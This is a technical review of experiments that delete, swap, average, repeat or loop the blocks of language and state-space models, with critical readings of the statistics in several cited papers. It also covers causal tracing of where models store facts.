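Middle repeat did more harm than skipping the middle blocks, even though it runs as many blocks as the intact model. Suppose M blocks each add a vector of length 1, all at right angles to one another, and ignore how the blocks respond to each other. Skipping all M blocks leaves the stream √M away from its value in the intact model. Using M copies of one block removes the other M − 1 vectors and adds M − 1 extra copies of the remaining one, so the distance is √(M(M − 1)). For five blocks, the distance is 2.2 with skipping and 4.5 with repetition. For ten, it is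 3.2 and 9.5.

Measurements of Llama-2-7B are consistent with this. Under middle repeat, the streams at successive depths became less similar, and their variance rose sharply in the last two blocks. After skipping, the streams kept nearly the same pattern of similarity as in the intact model.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle blocks do different jobs. That is probably right, but repeating a block many times can worsen the model's output for another reason. A block that corrects an estimate by a fixed step will overshoot if it runs five times, even if its neighbours make similar corrections. Copying a block over just one other block is a better test of whether the two do the same job.

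### Two distances between blocks

Garcia's *No Free Swap* uses single copies and single swaps. Let P be the intact model's next-token distribution, P_{i←j} the distribution after block j's weights overwrite block i's, and P_{i↔j} the distribution after the two blocks trade places. The two distances, with the KL divergence averaged over a set of prompts, are

```
replacement(i, j) = max( mean KL(P‖P_{i←j}), mean KL(P‖P_{j←i}) )
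interchange(i, j) = mean KL(P‖P_{i↔j})
```

Either block in a pair can be copied over the other, and the definition of replacement distance uses the direction that gives the larger distance. Garcia calls this choice conservative, but it widens the gap between replacement and interchange. Across 32 neighbouring pairs in Qwen3-8B, the average replacement distance is 1.13 using the larger distance and 0.75 using the mean of the two directions, though the ranking of the pairs is nearly the same.

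Garcia tested all 276 pairs of GPT-2-Medium's 24 blocks on 100 varied prompts of 128 tokens. The replacement distance was below 0.10 for 98 pairs, including 18 below 0.05. Blocks 4 and 5 were the closest, with an average distance of 0.036, though one prompt gave 0.25. Blocks 0 and 1 were 2.60 apart, as expected if the first block works as an extension of the embedding. The paper reports distances above 2.0 for every pair that includes the last block, which contradicts its statement that blocks 0 and 1 are the only neighbouring pair above 0.10.

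Interchange and replacement gave about the same distances in GPT-2 models, but the distances differed widely in other models. Garcia tested 102 pairs of blocks in Qwen3-8B, each at most three positions apart, using 500 prompts. Interchange gave a distance below 0.10 for 18 pairs, while replacement gave none that low. Swapping blocks 25 and 26 gave a distance of 0.056, compared with 0.334 for copying one over the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, interchange again gave lower distances than replacement for all 31 neighbouring pairs, but the replacement distances were also small, with 27 pairs below 0.05.

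Garcia reports that interchange was no worse than replacement in any tested pair, but this does not hold in small models that Garcia trained from scratch. In one with 152 million parameters, the interchange distance was typically about a third of the replacement distance for neighbouring blocks, but 1.4 times as large for blocks four positions apart. One likely reason is that swapping distant blocks misplaces two functions and changes the input to every block between them, whereas copying one block over another misplaces only one function.

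### Which blocks look safe to delete

Garcia also used the two distances to choose which blocks to delete, scoring each block by its smallest distance to any other and deleting the lowest-scoring blocks first. The rationale for the interchange score is that if swapping two blocks makes little difference, their contributions are nearly independent, so the model should lose little without the weaker one. This does not follow in general, because two blocks that write large, unrelated vectors can be swapped without hurting the model, but deleting either would still remove a large contribution.

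The table gives the rise in perplexity on WikiText-2 after deletion, without retraining.

| Blocks deleted | Score used | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interchange | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| 1 | Replacement | 11.2% | 9.2% |
| 3 | Interchange | 10.2% | 40.3% |
| 3 | Replacement | 48.1% | 39.1% |
| 5 | Interchange | 45.4% | 85.0% |
| 5 | Replacement | 116.5% | 84.7% |

The choice of score matters greatly in Qwen3-8B, but the table overstates how well interchange works. For three and five deletions, Garcia restricted the interchange choices to blocks 15 to 21, where swaps had done little damage. When the choices were spread over more of the stack, deleting three and five blocks raised perplexity by 15.3% and 55.1% respectively. Deleting a random set of three raised it by 17.2%, so much of the difference between the two scores arises because the replacement score picked late blocks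 (28, 31 and 32) that are important to the model's performance.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the interchange and replacement scores selected blocks from different parts of the stack, but deleting either set did the same damage. For three deletions, the interchange score selected blocks 24 to 26 and the replacement score selected blocks 9 to 11. Deleting a random set of three did about as well as either, raising perplexity by 40.4%. For five deletions, both scores did much better than a random choice, which raised perplexity by 142%.

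Across the tested pairs in Qwen3-8B, replacement distance predicted the damage from deleting a block better than interchange did, with a rank correlation of 0.78 against 0.62. Interchange was better for the few blocks at the bottom of its ranking, which are the ones an engineer would delete. In GPT-2-Medium, the correlation for replacement was −0.23. Garcia treats this as support for the score, but a negative correlation means that deleting closer pairs tended to do more damage.

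An engineer who only wants a smaller model can test deletions directly. Greedy search over deletions nearly matched the best interchange choices in Qwen3-8B and beat them in Llama-3.1-8B, where perplexity rose by 28.3% with three blocks removed and 57.2% with five. In a timed comparison on Qwen3-8B, greedy search took 208 seconds and the interchange method took 359.

### How the gap grows during training

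Garcia used Pythia's published checkpoints from throughout training to trace when the two distances diverge. The average gap (replacement minus interchange, over neighbouring pairs) grew from 0.035 at random initialization to 0.263 at the end of training in Pythia-410M, and from 0.034 to 0.403 in Pythia-1.4B. The growth was unsteady and concentrated in a few pairs. At the end of training, the median gap in Pythia-1.4B was 0.067, while the largest was 2.36.

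Some growth is expected, because an untrained model's predictions barely depend on what its blocks do. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, tracked the effect of skipping blocks in six training runs of Pythia-160M. Between steps 14,000 and 143,000, the share of top predictions that changed when they skipped a block rose from 29% to 37%, and the average block's contribution grew from 0.39 to 0.59 of the size of the residual stream. A disturbance of fixed relative size affected the output slightly less at the end of this period than at the start, so skipping a block had more effect because blocks contributed more, not because later blocks had become more sensitive.

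Larger contributions would also widen the gap between Garcia's distances, because only overwriting discards a contribution. But skipping does not become more harmful in every model. Tao and colleagues found that in OLMo-2 7B, the share of predictions on general text that skipping changed fell from 14.6% to 13.1%.

The result also depends on whether the gap is measured in absolute or relative terms. Garcia trained two 24-block models from scratch and tracked the ratio of interchange to replacement. Between steps 5,000 and 30,000, the average ratio rose from 0.38 to 0.83 in one model and from 0.46 to 0.68 in the other, so the relative advantage of interchange shrank. The absolute gap grows over training in the Pythia results, but this does not establish that blocks steadily become easier to swap than to copy.

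Rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, does not seem to cause the gap, although several of the models with large gaps use it. When Garcia switched off the rotation in Qwen3-8B, the gap persisted and even widened in 10 of 12 pairs. Small models also had the same pattern of low ratios for neighbouring blocks and high ratios for distant ones, whether or not they were trained with rotary encoding.

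### Similar representations, different functions

Instead of testing edits, some researchers look for redundant blocks by comparing the streams before and after them. A common measure is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for comparing neural networks. To compare two depths, a researcher runs the same n inputs through the model and stores the vectors from one depth as the rows of X and those from the other as the rows of Y. After subtracting the average row from each matrix, the researcher computes

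```
K = X X^T,   L = Y Y^T
CKA = Σ_ij K_ij L_ij / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)
```

K contains the dot product of every pair of inputs at the first depth, L contains the same products at the second, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. CKA is therefore the cosine between two tables of similarities. It is 1 if the pattern of similarity is the same at both depths, and it doesn't change if one set of vectors is rotated, reflected or uniformly rescaled.

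Even when two depths have a high CKA, the block between them can still affect the model's output. Suppose one number in the stream is positive when the answer is "yes" and negative when it is "no", and a block reverses its sign for every input. The dot products between inputs stay the same, so CKA is 1, but deleting the block would reverse every answer.

CKA compares the streams at two depths, not how each block would respond to the same input, so a high CKA does not mean that two blocks compute the same function. In Qwen3-8B, Garcia's CKA score selected block 7 for deletion, which raised perplexity by 9.6%. The interchange score selected block 17, which raised it by 2.5%, while deleting a randomly chosen block raised it by 6.6%. Men and colleagues' block influence score also selected block 17, so similarity measures can find a good candidate, but confirming it requires making the edit.

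Low CKA can be just as misleading. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment with two identical sets of vectors. Moving a single input's vector in one set reduced CKA almost to zero without making the classes any harder to separate.

### Averaging two blocks' weights

Garcia tried to merge blocks 4 and 5 of GPT-2-Medium, the closest pair in the model, by averaging their weights and putting the average in both positions. The KL divergence from the original model was 1.85, about 51 times the divergence from copying one block over the other.

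Averaging can fail even when two blocks compute the same function. Suppose one MLP has two neurons, the first copying positive values of the first input number to the first output and the second doing the same for the second number. Another MLP has the same neurons in the opposite order, so both turn the input (4, 0) into (4, 0). If their weight matrices are averaged, each neuron sums half of each input number and adds half of the result to each output, so the merged MLP gives (2, 2). Reordering the neurons before averaging would fix this example, but separately learned blocks usually differ in more than neuron order.

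Copying one block over another avoids this problem but had no advantage over deletion in GPT-2-Medium. The intact model's perplexity on WikiText-2 was 19.19, and deleting block 5 raised it to 20.17. Copying block 4 over block 5 raised it to 20.45, and copying block 5 over block 4 raised it to 20.25. Averaging is not always so damaging. Calvo González and colleagues found that merging runs of blocks in Llama-2-7B gave nearly the same perplexity as deleting them. Even then, averaging has no practical advantage, since deletion is simpler.

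### Reordering Mamba

No published study seems to have swapped or shuffled the blocks of a trained pure Mamba model. The closest work, *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (Abbes, Islah and colleagues, 2026), skipped blocks one at a time. In transformers, skipping early blocks, often the very first, did the most damage. In Mamba models, blocks at both ends of the stack mattered most, and the first block accounted for a smaller share of the total damage than in transformers.

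*Demystifying the Token Dynamics of Deep Selective State Space Models* (2024) reorders tokens rather than blocks, but one of its comparisons is relevant to copying. A Mamba model trained with the same weights in every layer had a perplexity of 20.51 on WikiText-103, compared with 16.46 for a model of about the same size with separate weights. A model trained with shared weights can adapt to them, so this is weak evidence about the effect of overwriting a block after training. Theoretical work such as *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) concerns the order of attention and recurrent layers, which is a different question.

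The missing experiment, swapping blocks in a pure Mamba stack, would be easy to run because all the blocks have the same shape, and each builds its own recurrent state from its new input if the edited model reads a text from the beginning. A researcher who swapped blocks partway through a text would also have to decide whether to move each block's state with it. The first-order analysis also applies to Mamba, but the deletion results cannot show whether neighbouring blocks interact weakly enough to be swapped.

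## Running the same blocks more than once

Filling the middle of Llama-2-7B with copies of one block ruined the model, partly because each copy replaced a block that did something else. Running some blocks a second time keeps every original block and adds steps. Researchers do this in four ways, which differ in when the repetition starts and whether the repeated blocks can become different from one another.

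| Procedure | Weights of the repeated blocks | Parameters | Computation per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat blocks of a finished model without training | Identical | Unchanged | Higher than before |
| Duplicate blocks of a finished model, then train on | Identical at first, then usually free to differ | Higher if the copies can differ | Higher than before |
| Grow a model by duplicating blocks during training | Identical when copied, then free to differ | As in a standard model of the final depth | As in a standard model of the final depth |
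| Train with shared weights from the start (looping) | Identical throughout | Fewer than in a standard model of equal depth | As in a standard model of equal depth |

Repeating a trained model's blocks without further training tests what the model has already learned. Procedures that train the model with repeated blocks let the blocks adapt to the repetition, so a gain may come from the training.

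### What a second pass does

A model with blocks numbered 0 to 7 normally runs them in that order. If a researcher repeats blocks 3 to 5, the order becomes

```
0 1 2 3 4 5 3 4 5 6 7
```

When blocks 3 to 5 run twice in a row, the only new transition is from block 5 back to block 3, since block 6 still follows block 5. Repeating a run of blocks once adds only one new transition, however long the run is. Block 3 is more likely to process block 5's output well if both are in the middle of the stack, where blocks largely share a representation.

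A second pass can help if the blocks refine an estimate. Suppose a number in the stream starts at 0 and should reach 8. A block that halves the remaining gap brings the number to 4 on the first pass and 6 on the second. But a block that adds 8 reaches 8 on the first pass and overshoots to 16 on the second.

Repeating blocks adds no parameters, because the program can reuse the weights, but it takes more computation. Repeating 7 blocks of an 80-block model adds almost 9% to the computation. The passes have to run one after another, so the extra time is hard to avoid. Each repeated attention block also needs a second cache of keys and values, which in the Granite model would add 1,024 numbers per token. A repeated recurrent block needs only a second state of fixed size.

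### Seven blocks of Qwen2-72B

The developer David Noel Ng calls his version of the first procedure RYS, for "Repeat Your Self". In *LLM Neuroanatomy*, Ng (2026) recounts how he took a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B in mid-2024, ran seven of its middle blocks twice, and reached first place on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard ranked open models on six benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, graduate-level science and instruction following.

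Ng chose the run by searching over its start and end. For every pair (i, j), he ran blocks i to j − 1 twice and scored the model. A stack of n blocks has n(n+1)/2 such pairs, or 3,240 for 80 blocks, so the tests had to be short. In one, the model did hard arithmetic, such as cube roots of large numbers, without written working and got partial credit for correct digits. The other came from EQ-Bench, in which the model reads a social dialogue and rates the strength of four emotions from 0 to 10.

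The search did not use the leaderboard's benchmarks, so the result is better evidence than a high score on the search questions would be. Five of the six benchmark scores rose, by between 0.3% and 17.7%, and one fell by about 2%. The average rose by 2.6%. Ng's Hacker News post announcing the work, *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (posted as dnhkng), incorrectly reported improvements on all the benchmarks.

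In the same announcement, Ng wrote that "single-layer duplication does nothing" and that only runs of about seven blocks work. He inferred from this that pretraining forms discrete circuits in the stack that work only when kept whole.

### One block gives most of the gain

Ng's later experiments don't fit that claim well. In *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), he searched Qwen3.5-27B, a hybrid model with 64 blocks, by scanning single runs, repeating each block up to eight times, combining several runs, and training a predictor to rank two million further configurations. All these searches used 16 arithmetic questions and 16 social scenarios. He then retested 397 leading candidates on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 scenarios.

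The table lists the configurations that no smaller one matched. Gains are in points on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Blocks run twice | Extra blocks | Arithmetic | Social scenarios | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1.6% | +0.018 | +0.095 | +0.112 |
| 31–33 | 4.7% | +0.021 | +0.097 | +0.118 |
| 30–34 | 7.8% | +0.028 | +0.098 | +0.126 |
| 26–33 | 12.5% | +0.028 | +0.101 | +0.129 |

Repeating block 33 alone gives 87% of the gain from repeating eight blocks. Ng counts it as a run of length one. If the 27B model uses softmax attention in every fourth block, like the rest of its family, then block 33 is a Gated DeltaNet block. The largest gain per repeated block in this search would then come from a recurrent block, which can be repeated without adding a cache that grows with context length.

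Repeating a single block also helped in a smaller model. The blog post *One Layer, +12%*, from Austin's Nerdy Things, describes a test of all 666 possible runs of consecutive blocks in the 36-block Qwen3-4B, plus the unedited model, on Ng's original 32 questions. Repeating block 21 raised the combined score from 1.054 to 1.179, or 11.9%. Repeating blocks 21 and 22 raised it by 13.2%, and repeating the 22 blocks from 14 to 35 raised it by only 14.0%, with 61% more computation than the unedited model.

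Of the 35 single blocks in the blog's count, 14 beat the baseline when repeated. That count alone is little evidence of an effect, since about half would beat the baseline by chance if repetition had no effect. The positions of the successful blocks are stronger evidence, because neighbouring blocks tended to have similar results. Blocks 19 to 22 all helped, as did blocks 17, 24 and 26.

Austin's Nerdy Things suggests that repeating a single block works at this size because blocks in small models are less specialized, whereas a larger model needs a whole run of blocks repeated. The comparison behind this mistakenly gives the gain from block 33 in Qwen3.5-27B as 1.5%, which is the increase in model size. The actual gain was 0.112, close to the 0.125 from block 21 in the smaller model, though the questions were different.

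### Choosing the best of many configurations

A search over hundreds of edits will find some that look good by luck. Suppose 100 edits all leave a model's true accuracy at 50%, and each edited model takes its own test of 50 questions. The standard error is 7 points, so the best of the 100 will score about 68% on average. In these searches every model answers the same questions, so some of the luck is shared and the best score is inflated less, but it is still inflated. Deterministic decoding doesn't fix this, because it removes the randomness in the answers but not in the choice of questions.

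Ng's results depend heavily on which questions he used. On the 16 social scenarios, no single block gained more than 0.013, however many times it was repeated, but block 33 gained 0.095 on the larger set. The best single run of blocks on the small tests, 24 to 34, had a combined gain of 0.210, but when he measured the leading candidates again, no configuration gained more than 0.129. The larger sets correct part of the problem, but he also used them to pick the four winners, so the winners' scores are probably still somewhat high. A third set of questions would give a fairer estimate.

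The clearest reversal is in *CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026), which tested 12 configurations of Mistral-7B-Instruct. Repeating blocks 2 to 4 raised the model's score on a short reasoning test from 29.4% to 70.6%, but lowered its score on a broader set of 250 questions from 52.8% to 47.2%. The first two percentages match 5 and 12 correct answers out of 17, which suggests that the short test had only 17 questions.

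In *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training*, the Hacker News user xlayn reports a replication on Devstral, a coding model with 24 billion parameters. According to the post, running blocks 12 to 14 twice improved three benchmarks and nothing got worse. Each score comes from 50 questions.

| Benchmark | Original | Blocks 12–14 repeated | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
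| Logical deduction | 0.22 | 0.76 | 27 |
| GSM8K | 0.48 | 0.64 | 8 |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.72 | 0.78 | 3 |

The gain in logical deduction is more than six standard errors, too large to be chance, but the other two gains are small enough that they could be. A score of 0.22 is surprisingly low for a model that solves 72% of the programming problems, and the original model may have produced some correct answers in the wrong format. If so, the second pass could have improved the formatting without improving the reasoning. Reading the 50 answers before and after the edit would show whether that happened.

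### No clear rule for model size

Panuganti concludes that repeating blocks helps models with up to 3 billion parameters and harms those with 7 billion or more. Ng expected roughly the opposite, because he thinks the functions of blocks are more entangled in small models. He reports gains in models with 27 and 72 billion parameters.

The evidence for Panuganti's threshold is thin. On the 250 questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B gained one correct answer (0.4 points), Qwen2.5-0.5B gained six and Qwen2.5-7B lost four. Only TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, gained a lot, from 16.4% to 26.4%. The unedited models' scores are also odd, with 60.0% for the 1.5B model but 49.2% for the 3B model and 50.4% for the 7B model. The benchmark's scorer looks for the expected answer anywhere in the output, so differences in writing style may affect the result as much as differences in reasoning.

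Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, trying every start and end point for the loop in Gemma 2 2B with a loop count of three. Every configuration scored below the original model on WinoGrande, and some fell almost to chance. The researchers suspect that repetition gives the blocks inputs unlike those in training. Using more passes than Ng did may also have lowered the scores.

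Their remedy is to average. If h is the stream after the first pass and F runs the same blocks again, the simplest version continues with

```
(h + F(h)) / 2
```

which keeps only half of what the second pass adds. Lys and colleagues used WinoGrande to choose the blocks, then kept that choice for the other benchmarks. In Gemma 2 2B, this version raised GSM8K from 25.0% to 26.0% and MMLU from 53.9% to 54.5%. Nearly all the gains they report are smaller than the standard error of a single score, and with the same averaging Llama-3-8B gained on two benchmarks but lost on three. Random noise of the same size as the second pass's effect did slightly worse than the real second pass in most comparisons, so the extra computation probably does something useful, but not much.

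### Are repeated runs indivisible circuits?

If a run of blocks were an indivisible circuit, repeating only part of it should do little, and shifting the run by one block should remove the benefit. Panuganti says known runs behave this way, with precise boundaries. In Mistral, for example, extending the successful run from three blocks to five turned the gain into a small loss. But this comparison again uses the short test, and in both searches with full scans, a single block gave most of the benefit. In Ng's larger test, the gain rose slowly as the run grew.

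The position and length of the best run also vary widely. Ng repeated seven blocks in the middle of Qwen2-72B, while xlayn repeated three in Devstral. XpressAI's *Qwen3.8 27B RYS GGUF* repeats blocks 16 to 19. Panuganti looks for promising runs between 10% and 25% of the way up the stack and near the very top, although Ng's scans found mostly damage at the top. The variation could reflect different circuits in different models, but a noisy search would also produce it.

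A commenter on xlayn's post, taliesinb, offers another explanation. Nothing in training without loops would make a few consecutive blocks contain exactly one repeatable function. More likely, several functions of different lengths overlap there. A second pass repeats some of them completely and others only in part, and the model improves if the gain from the complete ones is larger than the loss from the rest. On this account, changing where the repeated run starts or ends changes that balance, sometimes sharply.

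Ng also compared streams across languages by running an English sentence about photosynthesis, an English line of poetry and Chinese translations of both through Qwen3.5-27B. Averaged over depth, the cosine similarity was 0.92 between translations and 0.88 between different sentences in the same language. In the middle of the stack, similarity depended more on content than on language. He argues from this that a run of blocks there can be repeated safely because its input and output have similar form.

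That is a reasonable explanation of why the junction does little harm, but it is evidence of a shared representation, not of separate functions. The evidence also comes from only four sentences. Ng subtracts the average of their vectors at each depth and interprets the resulting negative similarities as active separation of content from language. But subtracting the average makes the four vectors add up to zero, so some similarities must be negative. If the vectors have equal lengths, their six pairwise similarities average −1/3.

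Testing whether a run of blocks is an indivisible circuit would require separately repeating the whole run, each of its parts, and neighbouring runs of the same length, then comparing the results on a large test not used in the search. Ng's interpretation would be much stronger if repeating the whole run improved the score a lot and repeating its parts barely improved it.

### Repeating only attention

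Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, repeat attention sublayers instead of whole blocks. They report that duplicating the first attention sublayers once or twice often improves performance considerably on a range of language tasks, with and without fine-tuning.

This seems to conflict with the damage that other experimenters found near the input. In Qwen3-4B, repeating long runs that began before block 5 produced garbage. However, repeating a whole block also applies its MLP again, and the MLPs in the first blocks convert raw token vectors into the form that later blocks use. Repeating that conversion could do harm even if running attention twice helps. Repeating a single early block was not always harmful either, as repeating block 2 of Qwen3-4B raised its score by 3.4%. No one seems to have compared repeating attention, MLPs and whole blocks in the same model,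 a test that would show whether repeating the MLP causes the damage.

Fine-tuning could also repair the junction where the model jumps back. Ng suggests training small added matrices only in the blocks on either side of it, though he has not tried this.

### Growing a model from the middle

A developer can also duplicate blocks while the model is still in training. Training starts with a shallow model, which takes less computation per step, and new blocks start as copies of trained ones instead of random weights. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, compare two such methods, MIDAS and LIDAS. Both add four blocks at a time. MIDAS divides the stack into groups of four and copies the middle group, while LIDAS copies the four blocks at the exact centre. With eight blocks, LIDAS produces

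```
0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7   →   0 1 2 3 4 5 2 3 4 5 6 7
```

Each copy starts with its original's weights and optimizer state (the running averages that set the size of its updates). The two then diverge because they are at different depths and receive different inputs and gradients.

The larger models in the comparison have 1.7 billion parameters and 24 blocks. The grown versions go from 4 blocks to 24 in six stages, and each stage's length is proportional to its number of blocks. Of the 170,000 growth steps, about 8,100 use 4 blocks and 48,600 use all 24, and another 30,000 steps at full depth follow. On this schedule, training the blocks takes about 76% of the computation needed for a model that has 24 blocks throughout. Kapl and colleagues put the saving for the whole model at roughly 20%.

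### Sharing weights from the start

A looped model runs the same weights several times in each forward pass throughout training. A model that runs 4 blocks six times each has the parameters of a 4-block model but the computation and cache of a 24-block one. Other designs loop only the middle of the stack and give the beginning and end their own blocks.

Kapl and colleagues trained looped, grown and standard models on about 400 billion tokens each. The reasoning primitives in the last column are short synthetic tasks, such as copying a sequence of words or finding the value of c after reading "a=3, b=8, c=a, d=b". All columns except loss are percentages.

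| Model (1.7B configuration) | Different blocks | Blocks run | Loss | Recall of facts | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24 | 24 | 1.96 | 18.6 | 13.6 | 34.6 |
| MIDAS | 24 | 24 | 1.97 | 18.4 | 15.9 | 40.9 |
| LIDAS | 24 | 24 | 1.96 | 19.1 | 18.2 | 48.0 |
| Standard, half depth | 12 | 12 | 2.01 | 17.3 | 5.4 | 35.4 |
| 12 blocks, run twice | 12 | 24 | 2.07 | 15.3 | 3.3 | 41.2 |
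| 4 blocks, then 4 run four times, then 4 | 12 | 24 | 2.05 | 17.0 | 6.9 | 39.9 |
| 4 blocks, run six times | 4 | 24 | 2.12 | 15.1 | 3.4 | 33.8 |

LIDAS does best on the primitives by a wide margin and does no worse elsewhere. Depth alone doesn't explain the gain, since the standard model scores no higher on these tasks with 24 blocks than with 12. The result depends on model size, though. At 360 million parameters, LIDAS scored 31.6, the standard model 30.0 and MIDAS 28.4. Kapl and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between training runs, so the smaller differences are hard to interpret.

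With the number of parameters fixed, looping helps less consistently than they claim in their summary. Running 12 blocks twice took twice the computation of running 12 blocks once, but gave a higher loss and lower scores on both factual recall and word problems. It helped mainly on the primitives. Looping only the middle blocks worked better and also improved scores on word problems, but the loss was still higher than with the 12 blocks run once. Factual recall seems to depend on parameters, while copying and following assignments benefit from repeated steps.

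### Similar habits, different tolerance for swaps

Kapl and colleagues argue that growing and looping both help because they lead the model to repeat similar computation at different depths. Using the depth measurements of Csordás and colleagues, they found that late blocks mattered more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one, and that the stream's norm grew more slowly. The relative size of attention's contributions rose and fell in a cycle of four blocks, which matches both the size of the groups that LIDAS copies and the length of the loops. In each cycle, one block depended directly on most of the earlier ones.

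However, the models responded differently to changes in block order. Kapl and colleagues swapped blocks in the middle of the stack and measured accuracy on LAMBADA and on assignment problems. The model that loops the same four blocks six times lost far more accuracy than the standard model or LIDAS. Swapping runs of two blocks gave the same pattern. The model that loops only its middle blocks, with unrepeated blocks at both ends, was about as robust as LIDAS.

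Shared weights therefore don't make neighbouring blocks interchangeable. Each block does the same operation on every pass through the loop, but the four blocks within a cycle can still do four different things that have to happen in order. With only four blocks in the whole stack, the same weights also have to process input embeddings at the bottom and prepare predictions at the top. Kapl and colleagues suggest that separate blocks at the ends take over these tasks, which leaves the middle blocks free to learn steps that tolerate reordering.

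### Looping a grown model

If grown models already repeat similar steps, running some of those steps again might help without further training. Kapl and colleagues tested this by repeating four consecutive blocks in the middle of each 1.7B model. On one copying task, the grown models' accuracy as much as doubled. Accuracy improved most with the first extra pass, usually peaked with the second, and often fell with further passes. The standard model rarely benefited.

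One likely reason is that a standard model has never trained with the kind of transition that repeating blocks creates. When LIDAS copies four central blocks, the output of the last one goes straight into a copy of the first, and the model continues training in that arrangement. A later jump back of four blocks creates a similar transition. The standard model's poor result is also a warning about RYS, because it suggests that an ordinary transformer may not have a useful run of blocks in the middle.

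Training with the extra pass made it useful in the standard model too. In the last 30,000 steps, Kapl and colleagues raised the share of mathematics in the training data to 20% and ran blocks 8 to 11 twice with shared weights. Compared with training on the same data without repetition, this raised GSM8K accuracy from 10.6% to 12.6% in the standard model and from 13.3% to 17.4% in LIDAS. The repetition adds no parameters, but each token requires 28 block computations instead of 24.

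Many looped models get worse when they run more passes than they did in training. Geiping and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with Huginn, a recurrent-depth language model that loops a few central blocks and varies the number of passes during training, so a user can choose how much computation to use on a prompt. Lys and colleagues cite it as evidence that looping the middle blocks can substitute for greater depth and improve reasoning without adding parameters. According to Kapl and colleagues, such models also make better use of additional examples in the prompt when they run more passes.

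### Depth recurrence in state space models

State space models are already recurrent over time. Looping their blocks adds a second recurrence, over depth, in which each pass reads the whole sequence of vectors from the previous pass and builds its own state from the beginning. Farsang, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *Reshape and Recur*, tested this in four types of state space model: LRU, S5, LinOSS and LrcSSM. All had six steps of depth. If each letter stands for a block with its own weights, the arrangements were

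```
ABCDEF   ABCABC   ABABAB   AAAAAA
```

On several time-series classification tasks, such as classifying heartbeat recordings, the looped models came close to the accuracy of the model with six different blocks. Running a single block six times reduced total parameters by a factor of 5.3 to 5.9. In estimating heart rate from sensor data, every looped arrangement matched or beat the corresponding standard model.

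Farsang and colleagues conclude that forcing the blocks to share weights steers training towards better solutions. Greater flexibility can't explain the looped models' performance, because a six-block model could learn identical weights in all its blocks and can therefore represent everything that AAAAAA can and more. For LRU, the looped models could also do much better than a model of the same size that runs its block only once, so the extra passes contribute too.

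They also let trained LRU models decide when to stop. After each pass the program compares the new prediction p_j with the previous one:

```
‖p_j − p_{j−1}‖ / ((‖p_j‖ + ‖p_{j−1}‖) / 2) < ε
```

The model stops looping once the relative change between passes falls below the threshold ε. The AAAAAA model usually ran two to five passes instead of six, with about the same accuracy, so looping here reduced computation as well as parameters. A small change between two passes doesn't guarantee small changes in later passes, but the rule worked on these tasks.

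These models are very different from Mamba-based language models. Their stream is only 64 numbers wide, and they choose among a few labels or estimate one quantity, which requires storing few facts. Language is more demanding, and the Mamba model that used the same weights in every layer had clearly higher perplexity than one of similar size with separate weights. No published experiment seems to have repeated blocks in a pretrained Mamba model the way Ng did. The closest evidence is his result for block 33 of Qwen3.5-27B, where a recurrent block probably ran twice inside a stack that also contains attention.

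## Patching a block's output and editing its weights

Deleting, moving or repeating a block changes how a model processes every prompt. Activation patching overwrites only one vector, after one block and at one token, during a single run, and doesn't change the weights. Researchers use it to look for where a model recalls a particular fact, and some have then edited the weights there to change the fact it recalls.

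### Tracing one fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed a form of patching called causal tracing. It runs the model three times for a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and a program records the stream after every block at every token.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so the model loses track of the subject.
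3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but after one block and at one token the program overwrites the stream with the vector from the clean run. The later blocks then run as usual.

In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. Suppose that restoring one vector raises it to 0.4. As a fraction of what the noise destroyed, the effect is

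```
(p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)
  = (0.4 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.43
```

Repeating the third run for every block and token gives a map of the effects. Late blocks at the last token of the prompt always have large effects, because the stream there already contains most of the prediction. A second region of large effects, in the middle blocks at the last token of the subject (the "le" of "Needle"), is more informative. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the stream at the last subject token after block 15 recovered 8.7 of those points.

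Restoring the stream brings back everything that earlier blocks wrote at that position, so this map doesn't show which block produced the effect. To find out, Meng and colleagues restored only the outputs of one kind of sublayer. At the last subject token, MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Restoring a single sublayer usually has too small an effect to see, so researchers restore several neighbouring ones at once, often five or ten. A peak at block 15 in such a map therefore reflects the combined effect of a group of blocks around it.

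Meng and colleagues also restored the stream while keeping the MLP outputs at that token corrupted. Restoring it in the lowest blocks then had almost no effect, while restoring it higher up worked nearly as well as before. This fits a process in which the early stream encodes the subject's identity and the middle MLPs add information the model has stored about it.

### Necessary or sufficient

Causal tracing tests whether a vector is sufficient to restore the answer when other parts of the run are corrupted. A researcher tests whether the vector is necessary by damaging only that vector in a clean run. The two tests can give different results. If two blocks can each supply "Seattle", either is sufficient, so neither is necessary. Self-repair has the same effect. If one block has to recognize the landmark and another has to look up its city, both are necessary, and neither is sufficient on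 its own.

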